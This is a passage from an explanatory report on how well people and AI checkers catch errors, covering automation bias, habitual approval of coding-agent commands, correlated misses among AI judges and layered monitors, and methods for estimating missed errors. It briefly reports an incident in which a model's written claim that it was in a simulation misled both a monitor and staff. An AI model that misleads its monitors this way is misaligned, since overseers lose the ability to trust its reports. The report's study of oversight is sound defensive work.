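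The participants' first verdicts did not become less accurate during the session, so the participants must have changed right answers to wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI. Participants' confidence in their own verdicts declined sooner than their trust in the AI. That is understandable if you have been told that the AI is right 96% of the time and it keeps disagreeing with you. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

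In the last ten recordings, the picture on the screen also didn't match the sound. The researchers added this as a further warning sign, but it may have confused people instead. A real malfunction would rarely cause a drop from 90% to zero within 40 patients. A slower decline might do less damage per patient, but would presumably be even harder to notice.

### Trust without feedback

People who never learn the right answers have difficulty noticing that an AI has become unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a language model for up to five minutes per question. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

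| | Model with a record of being right | Model with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | trusted 67% of the time | trusted 21% of the time |
| Participants got no feedback | persuaded them 38% of the time | persuaded them 48% of the time |

Without feedback, the two models were about equally persuasive, and the apparent advantage of the one that was always wrong is probably due to chance. Being right gave a model little advantage and helped only when participants had started out very confident. In a separate experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

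The researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong. In a pretest, 90 students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between two options. People who know their subject should be harder to mislead. But a supervisor may be in the same position as these participants when an AI does work the supervisor couldn't have done, and in such cases the supervisor often learns the right answer late or never.

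### Supervising a coding agent

Programmers can at least run the code an AI gives them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. In one of these, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

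Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They had checked the code in most of the other cases too, as a breakdown of the 71 shows:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came about without a targeted check, for instance by reading and editing the code. Most of the checking failed because it was too general. Participants reran the example from the instructions or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which would necessarily reveal the missing refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal them, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants misread evidence that was on their screens.

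In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal little. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the difference is the time it takes to fix something.

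Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

These results don't show that people check an AI's code less carefully than a colleague's, because there was no such comparison. In the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, participants without a hint found only 12% of the planted security flaws. But one result does look like complacency. After a task in which the agent's code visibly failed the tests, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is only weak evidence that a single success can restore trust.

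Feedback may help here as well. Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement. In the second half, more of their checks were relevant and they were better at recognising what they had found, though they did not check more often.

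### Approving by habit

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. Users might approve this many out of habit, or because they check the requests and find that most are fine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who rejects all 100, along with 600 harmless requests, approves 93%. A user who rejects 7% at random without reading also approves 93%, but lets through about 93 of the harmful requests. To distinguish between these two users, we would need to know what share of the harmful requests each approves.

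There is some direct evidence that people approve an AI's commands out of habit. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom described approving commands without examining them. One had checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several said they chose not to check because little was at stake. That may be sensible, but a single permission dialogue can cover both a trivial command and one that deletes a database.

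Professional developers seem to exercise control more before and after an agent works than while it is working. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that the developers it studied did little monitoring during the work. Before the agent started, they planned the work with it and configured what it could do, and afterwards they reviewed the results. Restrictions set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention later. A review after the fact can catch bad code before anyone uses it, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent an email.

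### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. On the first ten recordings in the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so they overrode more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Similarly, in a smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, an older model was right on 75% of the questions and people who had consulted it were right on 69%.

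Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for an unreasonable reluctance to use a machine's advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. Warning reviewers that a verdict comes from an AI, or that the AI makes mistakes, could therefore lead them both to catch more errors and to reject more sound work.

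Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the people were more accurate than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, it usually did worse than the AI alone. So adding a human reviewer to a very accurate AI can make the results worse, unless the reviewer steps in only where the AI is likely to be wrong.

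### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that people improved on an AI's verdicts in the cases where it was least confident. The AI searched the web for evidence and judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the AI's for all others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

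The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. These are the shares of right answers from individual raters:

| What raters saw | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Its search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with its reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |

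Showing raters quotations without the AI's verdict was the only kind of help that improved their accuracy where the AI was right and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong. This is probably because a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Neither search results without selected quotations nor a pair of opposing arguments from the AI made a measurable difference. With quotations for the raters and a majority vote, the combined accuracy on all the sentences reached 91.3%.

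The advantage of showing quotations didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters later, individual raters' accuracy on the full set without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer improved results, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made results worse. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore need retesting once they gain experience.

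This approach also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, because a person would never see an error the AI was confident about. It worked for these sentences, but in the study by Shi and colleagues, confidence was a poor guide to whether the human or the AI answer was right.

### AI support in medicine

Some of the best results for people working with AI come from medicine. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors used written reports to classify fatty deposits in the arteries of the neck. With help from the model DeepSeek-R1, they made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. In 33 of 800 readings, about 4%, a doctor who had been right without the AI was wrong with it. This automation bias occurred mostly in borderline cases, and the drop of 67 in the most common error alone was about twice as large.

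*AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial of AI-written reports on heart ultrasounds. The reports were no worse than those written by people, and the cardiologists who reviewed the drafts couldn't tell the two apart. AI help also made reports more consistent, but reports will agree even if several cardiologists leave the same mistake in a draft.

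The largest test was MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening. The false alarm rate was 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

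Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between two screenings and include those that the earlier screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results established that AI support was no worse. If all interval cancers are counted as missed, standard screening missed 26% of cancers and screening with AI missed about 20%.

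These figures measure radiologists and AI together. They are much better than the results of Dratsch and colleagues, who deliberately made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, which probably explains much of the difference. A good screening AI is wrong far less often, so radiologists can do better on average even if they strongly tend to follow it. Radiologists in the trial could have found fewer of the cancers that the AI overlooked and still found more cancers in total.

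## Do several checkers catch what one misses?

Standard breast screening uses two radiologists because one may notice a cancer that the other overlooks. Panels of AI judges and safety plans with several layers of monitoring rest on the same idea. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of errors (10% × 10%). A third such checker would reduce this to 0.1%.

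Real checkers tend to miss the same errors. The correlation between two checkers' misses, φ (the Greek letter phi), is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses a share p of the errors:

joint miss rate = p² + φp(1 − p)

With p = 10% and φ = 0.4, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6% of errors. The second checker then catches only about half of the errors the first one misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if their misses were uncorrelated.

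### Why separate checkers make the same mistakes

Two checkers can have correlated misses without ever communicating or sharing a bias, simply because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose every checker catches the easiest 80% of errors, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing any of the rest. Each checker then misses 10% of all errors. Two checkers both miss a quarter of the hard errors, which is 5% of all errors and five times the 1% expected if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation between their misses, φ, is 0.44.

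The best-known evidence comes from software. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among their outputs, an approach called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

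Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, to test whether three points lie on a straight line, several students checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

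Knight and Leveson suggest one possible explanation: testing removes unusual slips and leaves the mistakes many people make. If so, errors that have survived one check may be especially likely to survive another.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained the effect mathematically a year earlier. They define the difficulty of an input as the share of all programmers who might have written the program whose version would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen versions both fail is then:

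joint failure rate = p² + variance of the difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so failures are independent on average only in that case. In the coin-toss example, the variance is 0.04, which raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5%.

This calculation assumes that the same things are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) and showed that developing versions by different methods can make joint failures rarer. Their model replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the difficulties for each method, which can be negative. Suppose half the errors in a book are misspellings and half are wrong dates. A proofreader catches every misspelling and misses 20% of the wrong dates, while a historian catches every wrong date and misses 20% of the misspellings.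 Each misses 10% of the errors, but together they miss none.

Both positive and negative correlations occur in practice. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment on nuclear reactor shutdown programs in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults made programs fail together far more often than expected by chance, and others far less often. In the second group, one program's errors were always a wrong 1 and the other's always a wrong 0, so the two programs could never be wrong at the same time.

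### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 115. Many of the programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

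Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three that voted failed on 131. But one program caused 10,469 of the individual failures, more than half the total, and two sound programs can always outvote it. Voting did little to prevent failures from the shared fault. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, nearly as many as a single program at the 95th percentile (429).

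*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making AI-written programs more varied, using twelve models, mostly small or older ones, on 224 programming problems. After programs that failed three basic tests were discarded, the rest scored 0.88 on their own and 0.91 when five of them voted, on a measure of reliability averaged across the problems. That gain was 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped.

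### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common answer among 100 people.

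The average φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of k correlated ones:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For nine judges, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of this kind can't raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, but identifying the best judge requires an answer key.

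Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average φ was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest value, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation, since people often disagreed about the items too, and the judges shared a tendency to see contradictions where most people saw none. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, where one of two answers is better by a fixed standard. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has shown that newer ones are more independent.

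### When more votes let more errors through

A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges are inclined to say. Suppose each judge has a 20% chance of missing a particular error. A majority of nine judges, each deciding separately, will miss it only 2% of the time. If the error is deceptive enough that each judge has a 60% chance of missing it, the majority will miss it 73% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect when several versions of a program vote on the output. If more than half of all programmers would get certain inputs wrong, adding versions can eventually make the voting system worse. In one of their examples, the best number of versions was seven.

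Iyengar found that a majority vote among real AI judges can accept more wrong answers than a single judge. Eight judges assessed answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500, and a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of them. One randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, while the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, accepted 53.4%.

The extra verdicts also raised the share of right answers accepted, from 93.1% to 95.5%. Accepted answers become less reliable when the share of wrong answers accepted grows by a larger factor than the share of right ones. Here the first grew by 5.2% and the second by 2.6%, so the extra verdicts did slight harm, though they had a negligible effect on the number of problems solved. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, presumably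 because fewer of them fooled most of the judges. A team can find out whether extra verdicts lead its judges to accept more or fewer wrong answers by having them grade a sample of answers it knows to be wrong.

### Pooling every flag

The best evidence in favour of using several checkers comes from a study that didn't use voting. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting a necessary part of it. Eleven AI systems then reviewed the papers, and another model compared their comments with the list of errors:

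| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning (the best) | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service (the worst) | 30 | 125 |
| All eleven together | 93 | 3,641 |

Using all the systems together cut the misses from 29 to 7. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the benefit came from the differences between systems.

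The systems' misses were still correlated, and seven of the 100 errors escaped all eleven systems. If the misses had been independent, each error would have had about one chance in 6,500 of escaping them all, and probably none would have. All seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements that the study was registered in advance and that the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would have asked about these, but no system flagged their absence. More systems of the same kind would probably not have caught such errors.

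Litvak counted an error as caught if any system reported it, whereas the panels in Kohli's and Iyengar's studies decided by majority. This explains much of the difference in their results. Under Litvak's rule, adding a checker can't increase the misses, but it can add false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. Together, the systems caught 22 more errors than the best one alone, but they also made 3,129 more comments, or 142 for each extra error. Many of these comments must have been duplicates, and some probably pointed out real flaws that were already in the papers. Nobody knows how many were wrong, and an editor would have to read them to find out.

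### Any, most or all

The rule for combining the checkers' verdicts matters as much as the number of checkers. The next table compares rules for three checkers that each miss 10% of errors and raise false alarms on 5% of sound items. In the first two columns of results, the checkers err independently. In the last two, as in the coin-toss example, some items are hard: one in five errors and one in ten sound items. Each checker has a 50% chance of getting a hard item wrong and makes no mistakes on the rest.

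| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, some items hard | False alarms, some items hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Flag if any of the three flags | 0.1% | 14.3% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Flag if at least two flag | 2.8% | 0.7% | 10% | 5% |
| Flag only if all three flag | 27.1% | 0.01% | 17.5% | 1.3% |

If the checkers are independent, majority voting greatly reduces both misses and false alarms. On hard items, voting doesn't help in this example, because each checker is right half the time and so is the majority of three. Flagging an output whenever any checker flags it still removes three quarters of the misses. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, this rule catches between seven and eight more errors than one checker would and raises about 370 more false alarms.

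That is a good trade if false alarms do little harm. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. A needless red signal delays a train, while a wrong green one could cause a crash. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop when its programs disagree, so the rule doesn't work there unless a backup system can take over.

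Checking in sequence gives the same verdicts as one of these rules but requires less reading. It matters which items go to the second checker. Take the detector from the beginning of the report, which flags 90 of 100 errors and 495 of 9,900 sound outputs, and add an independent second detector with the same error rates:

- **The second checks only what the first flagged.** It reads 585 items and confirms 81 errors and about 25 false alarms. About three quarters of the remaining flags are real, up from 15%, but 19 errors now get through instead of 10. An item has to convince both detectors, so this is the rule "flag only if all flag".
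- **The second checks only what the first passed.** It reads 9,415 items, catches 9 of the 10 missed errors and raises about 470 more false alarms. This is the rule "flag if any flags". With a φ of 0.4, it would catch only about five of the ten.

OpenAI uses the first arrangement when its people read only what an AI monitor flags. A team using this arrangement can catch more errors by setting the monitor's threshold low and having reviewers remove the extra false alarms.

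### A second person may check less carefully

These calculations assume that adding a second checker doesn't change how the first one works. That is true of programs, but people often put in less effort when others share the task, which psychologists call social loafing. Dietlind Cymek (2018) found that people checked an automated system less often when they believed a partner was checking it too. The first reviewer may count on the second to catch anything serious, and the second may assume that the first already has.

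A second reviewer may add nothing if having a colleague makes both less careful. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 30% of errors. Two such reviewers would together miss 9% if they worked independently and just as carefully. If having a colleague raises each one's miss rate to 50%, they will together miss 25%. At 55%, they will miss about 30%, the same as one reviewer working alone.

Second checks are also often not independent, because the second person knows what the first concluded. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check about 3,600 of the doses, but the second nurse did so independently in only about 1% of cases. Usually the first nurse shared information that could steer the second, such as their calculated dose. There was no clear link between the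 required checks and fewer errors. A hospital or company can at least hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has given one.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook for nuclear plants, the source of the assumption that a routine check misses 10% of errors, allows for this kind of dependence with several levels that engineers can choose from. If a second checker would miss 10% of errors when working independently, their chance of missing an error that the first checker missed is 14.5% at low dependence, 23% at moderate dependence and 55% at high dependence. These levels correspond to φ values of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5 in the formula for the joint miss rate.

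### Layers with holes

The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of defence, such as an alarm, a procedure or an inspector, and its holes are the weaknesses in that layer. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Defence-in-depth for AI follows the same reasoning.

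We can multiply the miss rates of the layers in the picture only if an error that gets past one layer is no more likely than other errors to get past the next. In that case, four layers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss one in 10,000. But if each layer's 10% is made up of half the hard errors and none of the others, as in the coin-toss example, the four layers together miss 1.25%, or 125 times as many.

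Reason distinguished the mistakes of people doing the work from what he called latent conditions, such as understaffing or bad training, which can open holes in several layers at once. He didn't claim that the holes were independent. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system that its designers had tripled for safety. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, the model's written statement that it was in a simulation misled both the monitor and, at first, the company's staff.

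The usual remedy in engineering is to make the layers work in different ways. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles. For an AI agent's work, the equivalent might be a test that runs the code, a monitor that sees only the actions and a reviewer who checks the result against a source. Each relies on different evidence, whereas a single sentence in a log can mislead three models that all read it. People and AI also make partly different mistakes, though their mistakes overlap more once the people have seen the AI's answer.

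Even such layers can only be assumed to fail independently until someone counts the errors they all miss, and those errors are too rare to count easily when the layers are good. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 46,000 cases without a failure. For two layers of detection, that would mean testing them on about 46,000 errors without both missing the same one. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that, at the failure rates life-critical software requires, no feasible experiment could establish that separately written versions fail independently.

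## How can anyone find out how much a detector misses?

People usually check what a detector flags, so they find its false alarms, but they rarely check what it passes. A team can therefore know exactly how many of the detector's alerts were false without knowing how many errors it missed.

Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer scan of 500 people, only some of whom have a biopsy to establish the truth:

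| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. The biopsies found 55 cancers, of which the scan had missed 5, or 9%. Scaling up each group to include the people who had no biopsy gives an estimated 50 misses among 117 cancers, or 43%. The distortion caused by this uneven checking is called verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

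Scaling up assumes that the people who had a biopsy were typical of their group. If doctors chose the 40 because they had other worrying symptoms, the estimate of 50 missed cancers is too high. The estimate also depends on very few cases. With two cancers among the 40 instead of five, the estimated miss rate would be 23%, and with one it would be 13%.

### Auditing what passed

The most direct remedy is to pick passed items at random and check them thoroughly. Random choice removes the bias, but rare errors require large samples. The detector from the beginning of the report catches 90 of 100 errors and passes 9,415 of 10,000 outputs, including the other ten errors. A random sample of 300 passed outputs will contain none of those ten about 72% of the time. An auditor has to read about 2,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

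A random sample that turns up no errors still limits how high the error rate is likely to be. If something never happens in n random cases, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

If an audit of 300 passed outputs finds no errors, at most about 1% of all passed outputs are wrong. With 9,415 passed outputs, 1% is 94 missed errors, which is more than the 90 the detector caught. The audit therefore can't rule out a miss rate of 51%.

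An auditor can find more errors by concentrating on passed outputs that look suspicious. Suppose eight of the ten missed errors are among the 1,000 passed outputs with the highest suspicion scores. Reading a random 500 of these and a random 400 of the rest will turn up about four errors, whereas reading 900 chosen at random from all passed outputs would turn up about one. To estimate the total, the auditor counts each error from the first group twice and each error from the second group 21 times, because one in two outputs was read in the first group and one in 21 in the second. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends audits in which every item has a known chance of selection, which makes this weighting possible. The weakness is that a single chance find in the second group adds 21 errors to the estimate.

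The auditor's own mistakes also distort the estimate. An auditor who overlooks 30% of errors will produce an estimate that is 30% too low. False alarms can distort it more. If the auditor wrongly rejects 1% of sound outputs, a sample of 300 will yield about three supposed misses, when such a sample contains an average of 0.3 real ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this problem for AI models that label rare violations of a website's rules. Measuring a small false-alarm rate takes many items confirmed to be harmless, so the number of these largely determines how much human checking the method needs. In a small audit, a second person can recheck every supposed miss.

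### Planting errors

Testers can plant errors when real ones are scarce. If a detector catches all of 300 planted errors, its miss rate is at most about 1%, by the rule of three. This is much stronger evidence than 300 clean outputs, because every planted error tests whether the detector can catch one. If it misses 30 of the 300, its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones.

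Airports add images of weapons to luggage scans, which gives security officers practice and measures how many weapons they miss. Many countries require this system, called threat image projection, and officers who miss too many of the images have to retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where officers caught 88% of the planted weapons. But 51 officers who rated 600 of the images judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A smuggler would hide the gun better, so officers would probably miss more than 12% of real weapons.

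Planting errors to measure how many reviewers miss can also change how many they miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. Adding practice targets made people better at finding the letters they had practised, but practising only one letter didn't make them better at finding the other. A company that regularly plants one kind of error may therefore see its reviewers' scores improve while they still miss as many errors of other kinds.

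In software, the method is called mutation testing. A program makes a small change to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement, and runs the tests. If they all pass, they have missed the planted fault. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, used 1,502 serious bugs at Google to check how well such faults represent real ones. For 70% of the bugs, the original tests missed a planted fault that the tests written for the bug fix caught. In those cases, mutation testing would have pointed to the gap before the bug did any harm.

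For the other 30% of bugs, no planted fault gave this warning. Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of these bugs and found that for 23 of them, no obvious kind of small change would have helped. These included bugs caused by subtle configuration changes and by mistakes in the specification. Mutation testing can show whether tests would catch errors in implementing a specification, but not errors in the specification itself.

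For tests written by language models, it is less clear how well the share of planted faults caught predicts the share of real bugs caught. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found correlations from weak to strong, depending on how the results were combined, and suggested that the planted-fault score can be useful for comparing the models that write the tests.

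Planted errors need a reliable answer key. Some changes to a program don't affect what it does, so they shouldn't count as misses when a test doesn't detect them. Other undetected changes are real faults. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) found such faults, including one in a program that counts how often a piece of text occurs in another, which was missed because the tests never tried an empty piece of text. The work being checked may also contain errors that nobody planted. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) had to correct its answer key, and now uses a task only if two separately written programs find exactly the planned violations.

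### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can give an estimate of the errors that both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and ten errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, there are 30 in total:

estimated total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) / finds in common = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

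Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain unseen. This method is called capture-recapture. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen's count of fish migrating into a Danish fjord in 1896. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Software engineers have used the method since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

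The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reviewer found it. But reviewers tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the document also contains 20 errors that neither reviewer has the expertise to notice, the real total is 50, but the estimate is still 30. Reviewers with complementary skills make the estimate too high, because their lists overlap less than they would by chance.

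Mistakes in matching the lists also distort the estimate. If the lists describe two of the ten shared errors so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap drops to eight and the estimate rises to 37.5. Biologists have the same problem when they identify animals by their DNA. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, a misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that never turns up again, so the population looks larger than it is. A reviewer's false alarms can inflate the estimate of errors in the same way.

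Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows that the choice of sources can greatly affect an estimate of missed actions. Theodoro estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log, in a test system where interruptions caused real losses. Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults, leaving 277. One estimate compared the activity logs with the system's final state, such as changed records and sent messages. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions in 269 runs. Another estimate compared two activity logs that lost records in the same interruptions. Its interval contained the true number in only 10 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Theodoro warns that such a failure can't be detected from the results alone, so someone has to examine how the logs could fail together.

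### Correcting for a faulty judge

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the share of work it passes. With sensitivity as the share of correct work the judge accepts, and specificity as the share of wrong work it rejects:

true share correct = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 80% of a model's answers. The true share of correct answers is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Of 1,000 answers, 727 are correct and the judge passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 of the 273 wrong ones, for a total of 800.

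Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for medical screening in 1978. To use it, a team needs a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that people have labelled as right or wrong and that the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, worked out a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of this set. Writing p for the share passed, n for the number of answers graded, t for the corrected share, s and c for sensitivity and specificity, and R and W for the numbers of right and wrong answers in the calibration set:

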